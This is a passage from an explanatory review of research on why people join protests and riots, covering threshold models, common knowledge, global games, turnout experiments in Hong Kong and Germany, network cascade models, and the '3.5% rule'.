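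Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, offered a rival account based on a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990. They found that political discontent was a major cause of participation and economic discontent was not. They also argued that people joined because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew they had won, and might have answered very differently after a defeat.

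Lohmann also showed that some people will take part without overestimating anything. In her example, a revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join. What each person would lose by joining is a random amount between zero and the full value of success. A person joins if that loss, as a share of the value of success, is smaller than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will join, because her choice decides the result only in that case. This group has three equilibria, in which each person joins with a probability of zero, 3.6% or 28%. Lohmann conceded that crowds of hundreds of thousands are much harder to explain this way.

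If Lohmann is right, a new source of information will bring people out to protest when it reveals discontent that they did not expect and cannot attribute to the usual dissidents. Anonymous complaints that involve no risk or effort should have less effect than a dangerous march. The public also has to see the information. Lohmann judged that opinion polls, unlike the marches, had a negligible influence on the East German revolution because most people were unaware of the results.

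### Knowing what other people know

Suppose someone had mailed those results privately to every household. Everyone would have learned how many people wanted change, but nobody would have known whether their neighbours had read the results too. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that knowing what others know is essential for coordination. A person who will join only if others do needs to know what they know, including what they know about her. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

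An example from his earlier work on networks has four people, Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora. Each has a threshold of 2, meaning they will act only if certain that at least two others will, and each knows only their friends' thresholds. The friendships form a square, so Anna and Carl are both friends with Ben and Dora, but Anna and Carl are not friends with each other, and neither are Ben and Dora. Anna knows that she, Ben and Dora would be enough. But Ben does not know Dora's threshold, and Anna does not know Carl's. For all Anna knows, Carl would never join, in which case Ben could count only on her and would stay at home, as would Dora. Anna therefore stays at home. The others reason the same way, so nobody acts, even though each of them knows enough willing people.

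If the four friendships are rearranged so that Anna, Ben and Carl all know one another and Dora knows only Carl, then Anna, Ben and Carl act, because each can be sure of the other two and of what they know.

Public events solve the problem in a similar way, because people in a square can see that everyone around them is seeing the same thing. Leipzig's Monday prayers also had a fixed time and place, so nobody had to announce a march. The Local reports that West German television broadcast secretly filmed footage of the 9 October march, and that this sparked more protests in the East. The causal claim is a journalist's judgement, but it is plausible because East German viewers would have known that many of their neighbours watched the same channels. By Chwe's reasoning, that shared knowledge is why one broadcast could mobilize more people than a million private messages containing the same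 facts.

### Why slightly different information can settle the outcome

Common knowledge makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone knows a government's exact strength, they may all revolt because they expect others to revolt, or all stay home because they expect others to stay home. Threshold models with several equilibria have the same ambiguity. Global games, which economists developed in the 1990s, can remove it by giving each person slightly different private information about the government's strength.

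In a simple version, a government of strength θ falls if the share of citizens who revolt is at least θ. Citizens who revolt lose c whether or not the government falls, and gain 1 if it does. Those who stay home neither gain nor lose anything. Each citizen sees θ plus a small random error of her own, and has no other information about θ.

Citizens revolt if their estimate of θ is below some cutoff x\*, and governments fall if their strength is below some critical level θ\*. A citizen whose estimate is exactly x\* must be indifferent, so the probability she gives to the government's fall is c. For that to be true, her error must have a probability c of being larger than x\* − θ\*. When a government's strength is exactly θ\*, the citizens who revolt are those whose errors are smaller than x\* − θ\*, and they make up a share 1 − c. Since a government at the critical level faces a revolt just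 large enough to topple it,

θ\* = 1 − c.

If c is 0.3, governments weaker than 0.7 fall and stronger ones survive. With common knowledge of θ, any government with a strength between 0 and 1 could either survive or fall. Even tiny errors in citizens' estimates remove this ambiguity, because a citizen at the cutoff cannot tell whether most people's estimates are higher or lower than hers, and so cannot assume that they will all do as she does. The model then gives one prediction for each level of strength, though a small change in strength can still decide whether a government survives.

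That single prediction requires private information to be precise enough compared with public information. If everyone sees a sufficiently clear public signal, several equilibria can return. Some theorists deliberately build models with several equilibria. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (2010), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita modelled a small vanguard that uses violence before the population decides whether to mobilize. He assumed that the violence could not help people choose among the equilibria and could affect mobilization only through what people learn from it.

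The economist Chris Edmond (2007), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, added a government that can pay to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know that it may be doing this, but they cannot correct for it exactly because the amount of exaggeration depends on the government's true strength. A government that is certain to fall has no reason to pay for propaganda, and a very strong one has little need of it, while one that can only just survive exaggerates most. Edmond found that manipulation improves a government's chances of survival if citizens' information is precise enough. It can work even when they also have good private information that the government has not manipulated. *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2025) revisits whether the ability to manipulate information helps a regime survive.

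*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) presents a later version of the model that separates the quantity of information from its reliability. Once citizens have enough information, more of it helps the government, while greater reliability hurts the government, and a given percentage increase in reliability matters twice as much as the same increase in quantity. Edmond thought radio and mass newspapers helped early twentieth-century dictatorships on both counts, because people received more information from less independent sources. Social media may increase both quantity and reliability, and if they rise by about the same percentage, the government's chances of survival fall. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) criticized the idea, popular during the Arab Spring, that easily available information topples regimes. Edmond's model supports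 that criticism where a government can influence the new source, because citizens may then know more and still be less likely to revolt.

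## Do people really join protests and riots because others do?

The Leipzig marches are consistent with both Kuran's theory and Lohmann's. In a 2016 experiment in Hong Kong, Cantoni and colleagues changed how many people students expected at a march. Expecting a larger turnout made students less likely to join, the opposite of what Granovetter's model predicts.

### One true number on the eve of a march

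Hong Kong's democracy movement used to march every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In 2003 about half a million people took part and the government withdrew a security bill. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go. They also asked each student to guess how many of the others in the survey planned to go and how many would turn up, and paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% said they would go or probably would. The average guess was close to that, but individual guesses varied widely.

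On 30 June, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students that the true figure was 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

The same number is a pleasant surprise to someone who guessed 5% and a disappointment to someone who guessed 40%. If both react strongly, but in opposite directions, the average may show no effect at all. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately:

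| | Guessed too low | Guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 873 | 361 |
| Change in the turnout they expected from other students | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Marched, if not told the figure | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Marched, if told the figure | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| Effect on marching | −2.1 points | +6.4 points |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more of the other students planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. Across both groups, each extra percentage point of turnout that students expected among the other students lowered their own chance of marching by about 0.55 points. The researchers warn against taking that figure literally, because the news also changed how many people the students expected from the rest of the city.

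The Hong Kong result can't happen in Granovetter's basic model. If perceived turnout rises from 8% to 13%, people with thresholds in between should join and nobody should drop out, because F(13%) can't be smaller than F(8%). On average, these students responded in the opposite direction, so the result suggests more than weak cascades.

However, the result rests on only 37 marchers, 3% of the students. Among students who had guessed too high, 1 of 113 untreated students marched, compared with 18 of 248 treated students. Among those who had guessed too low, 10 of 288 untreated students marched, compared with 8 of 585 treated students, a difference that is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers checked how often chance alone would produce such gaps by randomly reassigning the treatment 10,000 times, and the results held up. The most obvious biases would also have worked against their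 finding. Students who took a high number as a sign that the march was worthwhile, or as a hint about what the researchers wanted, would have been more likely to go or to claim that they had.

Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for all three of their explanations: free riding, fear of a crackdown and the wish to show commitment. More altruistic students were more likely to march, as expected if marching contributes to a common good. The students thought larger protests were more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Students who marched after lowering their expectations of turnout had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views than other marchers' friends, and so had more reason to prove themselves. Of 59 people asked why they had joined the 2017 march, 27 said being politically active was an important part of their identity, though 28 said they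 believed the march would bring political change.

If danger explains the Hong Kong result, the opposite result should appear where larger crowds make protesters safer. Hong Kong's government tolerated small protests but might not have tolerated a very large one, so the chance of a crackdown rose with the size of the crowd. Where all protest is illegal, as in much of Eastern Europe before 1989, the researchers expect a crackdown at any size, so a bigger crowd only makes each person safer, as in Granovetter's riot. By this reasoning, the crowd could have drawn people out in Leipzig even though it did not draw out students in Hong Kong, but the experiment did not test this.

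### Opposite reactions to the same forecast

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, ran a very similar experiment with 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They told a random two thirds what share of participants in their city planned or were leaning towards attending, which was between 32% and 37%. About 11% eventually went. Expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher lowered a person's own chance of going by about 0.67 percentage points. Few people in Berlin or Munich probably feared a crackdown on a climate march, so free riding or the wish to stand out seems a more likely explanation there.

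A response of that size would dampen a mobilization campaign. Suppose a campaign would raise turnout by 10 points if nobody reacted to anybody else. If people foresee the final rise, x, and each point of it deters 0.67 points' worth of others, then x = 10 − 0.67x, so turnout rises by about 6 points. If each point instead attracted 0.6 points' worth of others, turnout would rise by 25 points. These calculations assume that the response is constant and expectations are accurate. Neither is likely to be quite true, but the calculations show how much a campaign's effect depends on whether expected turnout deters or attracts people.

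Expecting a large turnout can encourage people in one crowd and discourage people in another on the same day. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, studied two rallies of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-rallies against them. They recruited 1,464 likely participants, mostly through Facebook advertisements, and showed each a high or a low expert turnout forecast for both sides. For Berlin, the forecasts were 10,000 or 5,000. All the forecasts came from informed sources, so none were invented.

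Left-wing supporters who saw a high turnout forecast for their own side were 5.8 percentage points more likely to say they would certainly go, while AfD supporters who saw one for their side were 6.1 points less likely to say so. Neither group reacted much to the forecast for its opponents. These figures measure stated intentions, but photographs that participants sent from the Berlin protests supported the left-wing result.

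Hager and colleagues suggest that the left-wing supporters had more social reasons to go. They more often said they enjoyed rallies, and they knew more people who had been to them. Neither appetite for risk nor belief in the effectiveness of protest differed between the two sides in a way that could explain the gap. In Hager, Hensel and colleagues' *Political Activists as Freeriders*, canvassers for a major European party canvassed less after learning that more of their colleagues planned to canvass than they had believed. Activists with stronger social ties to the party did not show this effect.

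All these experiments gave people information privately. By Chwe's reasoning, this makes them weak tests of coordination, because private information creates no common knowledge. A televised crowd might have an effect that a line in an online survey does not. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan that was designed to address this problem.

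### Classmates and friends

The best evidence that people join protests because others do comes from people who know one another. In 2011, Chilean students protested against an expensive and segregated education system, and hundreds of thousands skipped school on national protest days. González used daily attendance records in *Collective action in networks* (2020) to study about 500,000 high-school students on 16 June, the first very large protest day. He defined each student's network as everyone who had shared a class with that student since 2007, about 80 people on average.

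A student's network had no effect on whether she skipped school until about half of it was absent. Above that level the effect grew, and it was strongest when 60% to 70% were absent. When nearly everyone in her network skipped school, a student was about 20 percentage points more likely to skip too. This roughly matches what Granovetter's theory predicts for people who wait for a majority before joining. The exact threshold is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Collective Action in Networks* (González 2018), put it at 40%.

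A response with that shape does not guarantee a tipping point. González estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in absence among a student's classmates raised her own chance of skipping school by less than one percentage point, so his model has only one equilibrium. On these estimates, classmates' influence amplified the protest but couldn't have started a mass walkout by itself.

Some students who skipped school also didn't protest. González counted uniforms in video images of the Santiago rally and estimated that about 22% of the students who skipped school in the capital were there. The others protested elsewhere or stayed at home. He roughly calculated that it took about 400 high-school students at the rally to draw in one more through these networks, although he thinks this understates each student's influence.

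Social networks may mobilize people through pressure as much as through encouragement. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Free Ride*, Eubank and Kronick (2021) used records of nearly all mobile phone subscribers in Venezuela. They found that people whose peers could easily observe their behaviour were much more likely to protest, and to sign a political petition, than otherwise similar people who were less visible. The comparison is observational, but it fits the idea that people have more to lose by staying at home if their friends will find out.

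An experiment in Hong Kong shows how such ties can form. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) offered randomly chosen students HK$350 (about US$45) to spend five minutes at the 2017 march helping to estimate crowd size. They paid for the task rather than attendance because they wanted to attract people who resembled ordinary protesters. A comparison group got a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations. Complete data came from 849 students.

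The offer raised turnout in 2017 by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no payment, the same students were still about 5 points more likely to march. By then their political opinions and their beliefs about other people were almost the same as everybody else's, but their friendships had changed. The researchers had divided the students into 98 groups by subject and year, and had varied the share of each group that got the offer from none to three quarters. The lasting effect appeared in groups where at least half had received it, and students in those groups also reported more new friendships with politically active people.

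A week before the 2018 march, the students who had received the offer were no more likely than others to say they planned to go, but they were more likely to follow through. Friends may have arranged where to meet, or made it awkward to drop out, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. There was little sign of a cascade in 2017, since students who had not received the offer were hardly more likely to march when many of their course-mates had received it.

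Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier Hong Kong experiment by separating friends from strangers. A student who hears that thousands of strangers plan to march learns about whether she is needed and how dangerous the march may be, which can keep her at home. If she hears that three friends are going, she can expect to enjoy the day more and her absence to be more noticeable. If they are right, the same student can have an ordinary threshold for her friends but become less likely to march as expected turnout across the city rises, and a single F(r) for the whole population would describe her badly.

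### Tipping in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because the researchers decide what people gain by acting together. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), the sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same picture of a face, each suggested a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different one, and varied their share from about 15% to 35% of the group. Most or all of the group switched to the new name when accomplices made up about a quarter or more of it, but the old name survived when their share was smaller.

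The 25% tipping point comes from a naming game, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a protest. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people take into account when they choose. The players also didn't risk arrest, and they cared little what the face was called.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), tested a situation closer to Kuran's problem. Participants chose between two options and paid a penalty when they failed to match others. Over the rounds, a growing number came to prefer the option their group was not using, so each had to weigh the benefit of switching against the penalty for not matching. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old option.

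Many groups stayed stuck with an option that had become worse for them. This happened even when they could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that gave everyone a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups switch. The first people to switch tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

Both experiments built in strategic complements by paying people to match one another. They show that people behave much as threshold models predict when they have a reason to do what others do. The field experiments tested whether potential protesters have such a reason, and the results varied.

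### Riots that spread like epidemics

Researchers can't ethically start riots as an experiment, so they fit models to police records. The French riots of 2005 began in a poor suburb of Paris after two teenagers died in an electricity substation while hiding from the police, and spread across the country over about three weeks. In *Epidemiological Modelling of the 2005 French Riots*, Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues (2018) fitted a model of how disease spreads to daily police data. In the model, rioting in one place raised the rate at which people elsewhere started to riot, with more effect on nearby places than distant ones. The only social characteristic included was the number of young men who had left education without a qualification.

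With these few ingredients, the model reproduced the rise and fall of the riots in place after place, including a wave that moved outwards around Paris even though the rioters did not travel. Distance mattered even though everyone in France could see the riots on television, which is some evidence that local influence had more effect than national news.

*A Mathematical Model of the London Riots and Their Policing* (Davies, Fry and colleagues, 2013) simulates the riots of August 2011. In the model, people decide whether and where to riot, and police may deter or arrest them. Places with many shops attracted more rioters, and long journeys put them off. The model reproduced the general pattern of which areas suffered most, but it assumed that participation was contagious, so the good fit does not establish that people joined because others did.

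Neither model can say whether the rioters had thresholds. In an epidemic, each contact with an infected person carries its own small risk, so a single rioter can recruit someone. In a threshold process, nothing happens to a person who is waiting for ten others until the tenth arrives. That is a large difference between individuals, but it can vanish in the totals. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly over the lower part of the range, so that F(r) = a + br. Then

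r(t+1) − r(t) = b × [r(t) − r(t−1)],

and each round of recruits is b times as large as the one before. An epidemic in which every new rioter recruits b others grows in the same way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how many rioters each person had seen before joining, and police records don't contain that.

Police movements can also make a riot look, on a map, as if it had spread from one district to another by imitation. *Epstein's riot model* describes a simplified version of a 2002 simulation by Joshua Epstein in which a person protests if H(1 − L) − R > T. H is her hardship, L is the government's legitimacy, R is the risk she perceives and T is a cut-off that is the same for everyone. R equals her aversion to risk, r, until the protesters she can see outnumber the police, when it drops to zero. Someone whose grievance, H(1 − L), exceeds T + r will protest in front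 of any number of officers. Someone whose grievance lies between T and T + r waits until the protesters outnumber the police. If she can see ten officers, her threshold is eleven protesters. If eight of the officers leave for another district, her threshold falls to three, and a riot may follow in the district they left.

### Why thresholds are hard to measure

Neighbours may protest at the same time without influencing one another. If the power fails in one part of a city, two furious neighbours might both go out to protest, though each would have gone alone. A researcher who knows only that people tend to protest when their neighbours do would mistake this for contagion. As with Granovetter's street full of umbrellas, people are responding to a shared cause, but here the cause is harder to observe. Friends also tend to resemble one another before any protest begins. And if two friends both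 march, either may have persuaded the other, a difficulty economists call the reflection problem.

González tried to get around this problem by looking at the former classmates of a student's classmates. Some of these more distant students, who attended other schools, had skipped school on an earlier protest day, 12 May. Their example might influence the student's classmates but should not otherwise affect her. In a simple comparison, a rise of 10 percentage points in absence among a student's network went with a rise of 4.9 points in her own chance of being absent. When he used only the variation that came from the more distant students, the figure fell to 0.9. Some of that drop may have technical causes, but it suggests that most of what looks like influence among classmates could be something else. Even the lower figure is reliable only if the distant students did not share her grievances,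 which they might have, since former classmates often lived in the same neighbourhood.

Relying on surveys alone can even reverse the apparent effect of expected turnout. In the German climate study, people who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to attend, but raising people's expectations made them less likely to. AfD supporters who expected a large rally were also keener to go than those who expected a small one, but a high forecast made them less keen. A plausible reason for these correlations is that enthusiasts overestimate how many people share their enthusiasm, as Granovetter suspected radicals do.

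Shared news also makes it hard to tell whether people protest because others do. *Protest without Romance*, a dissertation on protest in the United States, finds that participation spreads through networks and that heavily publicized events, such as police killings of Black people, mobilize protesters by drawing their attention. If protests break out in fifty cities after such a killing, both the news and the networks may have contributed, and researchers cannot tell from the timing alone how much each did.

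Even a perfect version of the Hong Kong experiment would not measure anyone's threshold, because it observes each person only once, at one level of expected turnout. If someone attends when she expects 17% turnout, her threshold is at most 17%, assuming she has one. If she stays home, her threshold may be higher, or she may have stayed home for an unrelated reason. Comparing groups shows whether F rises or falls over the range of beliefs tested, which in Hong Kong was a few percentage points either way. Granovetter's jump at a standard deviation of 12.2 depends on the shape of the whole curve, which no study has measured for a real protest or riot.

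### What cascade models leave out

Slee makes the more basic argument that researchers neglect organizations, symbols, trust and collective identity because these do not fit the networks of individuals exchanging information that make cascade models easy to write. Such a model assumes a network from the start, so a simulation that works well does not show that organizations were unimportant. A model in which protesters only reveal information also cannot explain why they choose symbolic dates and places.

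The experiments support him on identity and friendship. Marchers in Hong Kong cited identity about as often as political results, and the students who returned a year later had made new friends but had not changed their opinions. The march also had a fixed date whose meaning everyone knew. A defender of threshold models could reply, correctly, that Granovetter's definition of a threshold already covers all of a person's reasons, including her loyalty to a union or a church. But that broad definition makes the model explain less. If joining a movement changes who a person thinks she is, her threshold will change during the events that the model is supposed to predict from it.

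Slee also doubts Kuran and Lohmann's assumption that there is safety in numbers. A government can ignore a small protest but not a large one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. The Hong Kong students feared that a larger march would be more likely to bring a crackdown, which supports his view. He suggests that people may join large protests because those protests matter more, and because a divided country forces everyone to take a side. That would still produce a cascade, but tougher policing might strengthen it, since repression can make choosing a side more urgent.

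His objection to preference falsification is less persuasive. He argues that researchers can diagnose it only after an uprising, because beforehand people who are hiding their views look just like people who are content. A list experiment can sometimes tell them apart. Researchers show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with. Some people's lists include an additional, sensitive statement, and researchers use the difference in average counts to estimate how many people agree with it, without identifying who does. When Cantoni and colleagues asked students directly whether they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, about 22% said yes, compared with about 39% by the list method. The two methods showed no significant difference in support for Hong Kong independence. So researchers can measure hidden opinion in advance, at least where they can run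 surveys freely, and people may hide one view while speaking openly about another that sounds just as dangerous.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite the "3.5% rule", which sounds like a measured tipping point. It comes from a 2013 observation by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had compiled data with Maria Stephan on hundreds of campaigns since 1900 to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. None of those campaigns had failed after 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

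The 3.5% figure describes which campaigns won, not when people joined them, so it is not a threshold. It is not a tipping point either, because a movement could pass 3.5% one day and shrink the next week, or keep growing from 0.1%. Few campaigns have become that large, and those that did probably had other advantages, such as broad sympathy and soldiers unwilling to shoot. Their success does not show that adding marchers to a weaker movement until it reached 3.5% would make it win. Many campaigns won with far fewer people. Chenoweth has since identified two campaigns that failed despite passing 3.5%, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011, and has cautioned against treating the figure as a law.

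It is also unclear why a protest's size should influence a government. *Friday on My Mind*, a study of protest size and government concessions, points out that existing theories don't separate two mechanisms. If protests work by disrupting the economy, a small group that blocks a port may achieve more than a large one that fills a park on a Sunday. If they work by showing how widespread opposition is, the breadth of the coalition matters more. Under either mechanism, two crowds of 3.5% could have very different effects. The Hong Kong and climate-strike experiments also suggest that if people believed 3.5% guaranteed victory, some would stay at home once they heard that the target was within reach.

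## How do networks, phones and social media affect who joins?

In Granovetter's equation, each person responds to the whole crowd and counts everyone in it equally. Real people see only part of a crowd and care more about what their friends do. Turnout can therefore change with who knows whom, even if nobody becomes more willing to protest. Phones and social media change those connections, which makes them the closest precedent for what AI might do.

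### When friends count double

Granovetter worked through a case in which a friend has twice the influence of a stranger. A man with a threshold of 50% stands in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. Counting each friend twice gives 63 rioters (15 × 2 + 33) and 57 non-rioters (5 × 2 + 47). The share he perceives is 63/120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

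Friends can also hold people back. In the crowd with one person at each threshold from 0% to 99%, everybody riots if friendship makes no difference. When Granovetter added random friendships in simulations, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter. The person with a threshold of 1% needs to see one rioter in 100. If she has ten friends there who are standing still, and each friend counts twice, she in effect sees one in 110, which is below her threshold. The other crowd, which had nobody at 1% and stopped at one rioter, changed much less, with friendships rarely raising its total above five or ten.

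### Why more contacts can prevent a cascade

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts replaced the crowd with a network, in which each person watches only her own contacts and joins when a large enough share of them have joined. He wanted to explain why huge cascades are rare even though the small events that might start them are common.

Suppose everyone has a threshold of 18%, meaning they join once at least 18% of their contacts have. Someone with five contacts will join as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. Someone with six needs two, because one in six is only about 17%. Watts called people "vulnerable" if a single contact can bring them in. When a cascade starts in a large, sparse network, hardly anyone has two contacts who have already joined, so the cascade can spread only through vulnerable people.

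Now follow a link from someone who has just joined to one of her contacts. Let p_k be the share of people who have k contacts, and z the average number of contacts. The chance that this contact has k contacts of her own is kp_k/z, since people with many contacts are at the end of more links. A share F(1/k) of such people are vulnerable. If she is one of them, she joins and exposes her k − 1 other contacts. Each link therefore exposes, on average,

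(1/z) × Σ k(k − 1) F(1/k) p_k

further people, where the sum runs over every possible number of contacts. A single joiner can set off a cascade across a very large network only if this figure is above 1, which is Watts's cascade condition.

With thresholds of 18% and links placed at random, the figure is about 1.9 when people average three contacts and about 0.3 when they average eight. Cascades are possible when people average roughly one to six contacts. With fewer, the network is too fragmented, and with more, one joiner is too small a share of most people's contacts to move them. A technology that gives everyone more contacts could therefore make cascades less likely. This assumes that people respond to the share of their contacts who have joined. If they wait for a fixed number to join, extra contacts can only help cascades spread.

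A population near the top of that range can look very stable. In one set of 1,000 simulations there, only one starting event produced a large cascade, and nothing distinguished it beforehand from the other 999. That cascade reached almost everyone, because once a cascade has spread through the vulnerable group, the remaining people see that several of their contacts have joined, and they follow.

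### Hearing it from more than one person

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) argued that people often need to see several others adopt a risky or controversial behaviour before they adopt it themselves. They called this complex contagion. A cold or a football score, by contrast, can spread from a single contact. Repeated messages from one friend count as only one source. Several sources matter because a protest may be safer or more useful with more people in it, a surprising report is easier to believe when different people repeat it, friends' participation makes joining seem legitimate, and excitement builds when people gather.

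Granovetter's earlier work on job-hunting showed that acquaintances often spread news further than close friends do. Close friends tend to know the same people, while an acquaintance may link you to a distant part of society. Centola and Macy showed that such a link can spread news of a march without making people willing to join it.

One model arranges people in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on each side. If one participating contact is enough to recruit someone, a single link across the ring lets participation spread on the far side too. If everyone needs two such contacts, the person at the end of that link has only one and does not join. Participation then needs three links to spread across the ring, two to recruit one person and a third to her neighbour, who has her as a second contact. In general, when people need a contacts, a bridge between two neighbourhoods must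 contain a(a + 1)/2 links, which is three when people need two contacts and ten when they need four. Links placed at random will seldom land close enough together to form such a bridge.

Long links do more harm when they replace local ones. On the ring with four contacts each, neighbouring groups are joined by exactly three links, so losing one can stop the spread. With ten contacts each, there are fifteen links, twelve more than needed, and some random rewiring speeds up the spread. In simulations of 40,000 people on a grid, Centola and Macy found that a moderate number of random links helped when thresholds were low. Past a critical share of random links, cascades abruptly stopped happening.

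Some historical evidence supports this. Participation in the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign, the early Swedish labour movement and Chinese student protests spread through dense local settings such as neighbourhoods and dormitories. But people who live close together also share grievances and can talk face to face, which could also explain the spread. Centola and Macy knew of no study that had tested bridge width directly.

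*Complex contagions* (2022) describes how overlapping friendships on sites such as Facebook can form wide bridges between distant places. A platform that connects whole groups of friends in two cities may spread participation in a protest from one city to the other, while a platform that gives each user a few random acquaintances elsewhere may spread only news of the protest.

### How strict is the need for confirmation?

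The case against long links weakens if a few people will join after hearing from just one participant. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, returned to the ring and gave people a small chance of joining this way. In simulations with 1,000 people and about four contacts each, the contagion spread faster on the rewired network once that chance exceeded 0.74% per round. Occasional early joiners let the contagion get past gaps in the local links. Once a long stretch of the ring has joined, two of its many long links are likely to reach the same distant person. Random links also sped up the spread in simulations on hundreds of real social networks.

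Centola and Macy also tried a rule based on probabilities, and random links still slowed the spread. They attributed this to people dropping out when too few of their contacts were taking part. The proofs by Eckles and colleagues assume that nobody who joins ever leaves. Long links may therefore be more useful for spreading something people rarely undo, such as signing up for an account, than for sustaining a street protest that anyone can leave.

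Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) compared the two effects directly in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*. Suppose three linked people start a protest and everyone has six contacts. In a random network, they reach 14 others in the first round, each of whom hears from only one of them. In a clustered network, they reach six, but some of the six hear from two or three of them. Which network spreads the protest better depends on how likely people are to join when they have heard from too few participants to meet their threshold, and how likely they are to join once they have heard from enough.

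Across the combinations they tested, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in at most 22% of cases, and nobody knows how many real protests resemble those cases. Clustering helped most when almost nobody joined below the required number of contacts and almost everybody joined above it. A dangerous protest may well meet the first condition but probably not the second. In González's Chilean study, having nearly all of her classmates absent raised a student's chance of skipping school by only about 20 percentage points.

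### Hubs and people at the edge

In Watts's model, people with thousands of followers are the best people to start a movement if most others have far fewer contacts. If each contact has a 1% chance of belonging to the large connected group of vulnerable people, someone with five contacts has about a 5% chance of reaching that group, and someone with 100 contacts has a 63% chance. But in a dense network where most people have similar numbers of contacts, Watts found that ordinary people start most cascades because there are so many of them.

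Complex contagion weakens the hub's advantage further. A well-connected person hears about a protest early but also sees many contacts who haven't joined, so she may be slow to join herself. When she does, she is still only one source for each follower. Centola and Macy simulated networks that averaged one high-status person per neighbourhood, who could recruit every contact unaided. They kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive. Wide bridges remained necessary because the recruits then had to persuade others.

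A message can reach many people online without moving many of them to act. In *It's time for movements to rethink social media*, the campaigner Khalili (2026) describes making a video that asked viewers to sign a petition about a United Nations appointment. At least a million people watched it, but the number of signatures, which had been 49,000 two months earlier, barely changed during the week the video spread. Khalili suggests explanations including a link that was hard to find and a pitch that entertained people without convincing them. A lack of confirmation from friends might also explain the result, but this seems less likely because signing a petition is easy and safe, so people shouldn't need much confirmation.

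People with few contacts may also look reluctant because they join late, when their lateness only reflects their position in the network. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) showed this in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* by having everyone who was open to acting join when the share of their contacts who had joined exceeded the same fixed level.

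One rule for joining can produce many different thresholds. Suppose everyone has ten randomly chosen contacts and joins once at least six of them are protesting. When 30% of the population is protesting, about 5% of people have at least six protesting contacts. That share rises to 38% when half the population is protesting, and to 85% when 70% is. An observer who compared each person's moment of joining with the size of the whole crowd would record a broad spread of thresholds, though nobody is braver or angrier than anyone else. Here the network produces that spread, which is the F in Granovetter's equation.

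Wiedermann and colleagues also split the population into a share a who will certainly act, a share c who might, and the rest, who never will. The equation becomes

r(t+1) = a + cF(r(t)).

In a simulated population of 100,000, people had an average of ten contacts each. When 56% of the population was open to acting and people would join once a fifth of their contacts had, a committed minority of about 5% brought in nearly everyone who was open to it. When people needed half of their contacts to join first, no committed minority, however large, set off a large cascade, but one became possible again if the whole population was open to acting.

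At other settings the critical minority was around 20%, which the researchers considered consistent with the roughly 25% in Centola's naming-game experiment. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the model's results vary so much with its inputs. The model also places links at random, whereas a person's friends tend to know one another, and the researchers haven't yet fitted it to a historical case. Still, the derivation implies that a new way to keep in touch can change F, and therefore turnout, without changing anyone's political views or appetite for risk.

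### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Earlier researchers had found that online activity and protest were correlated. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues, for instance, linked the content of Twitter messages to later protests in the Middle East and North Africa. But angry people both post and protest, so this does not show that posting led anyone to protest. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used the history of VK, Russia's dominant social network, to get around this problem.

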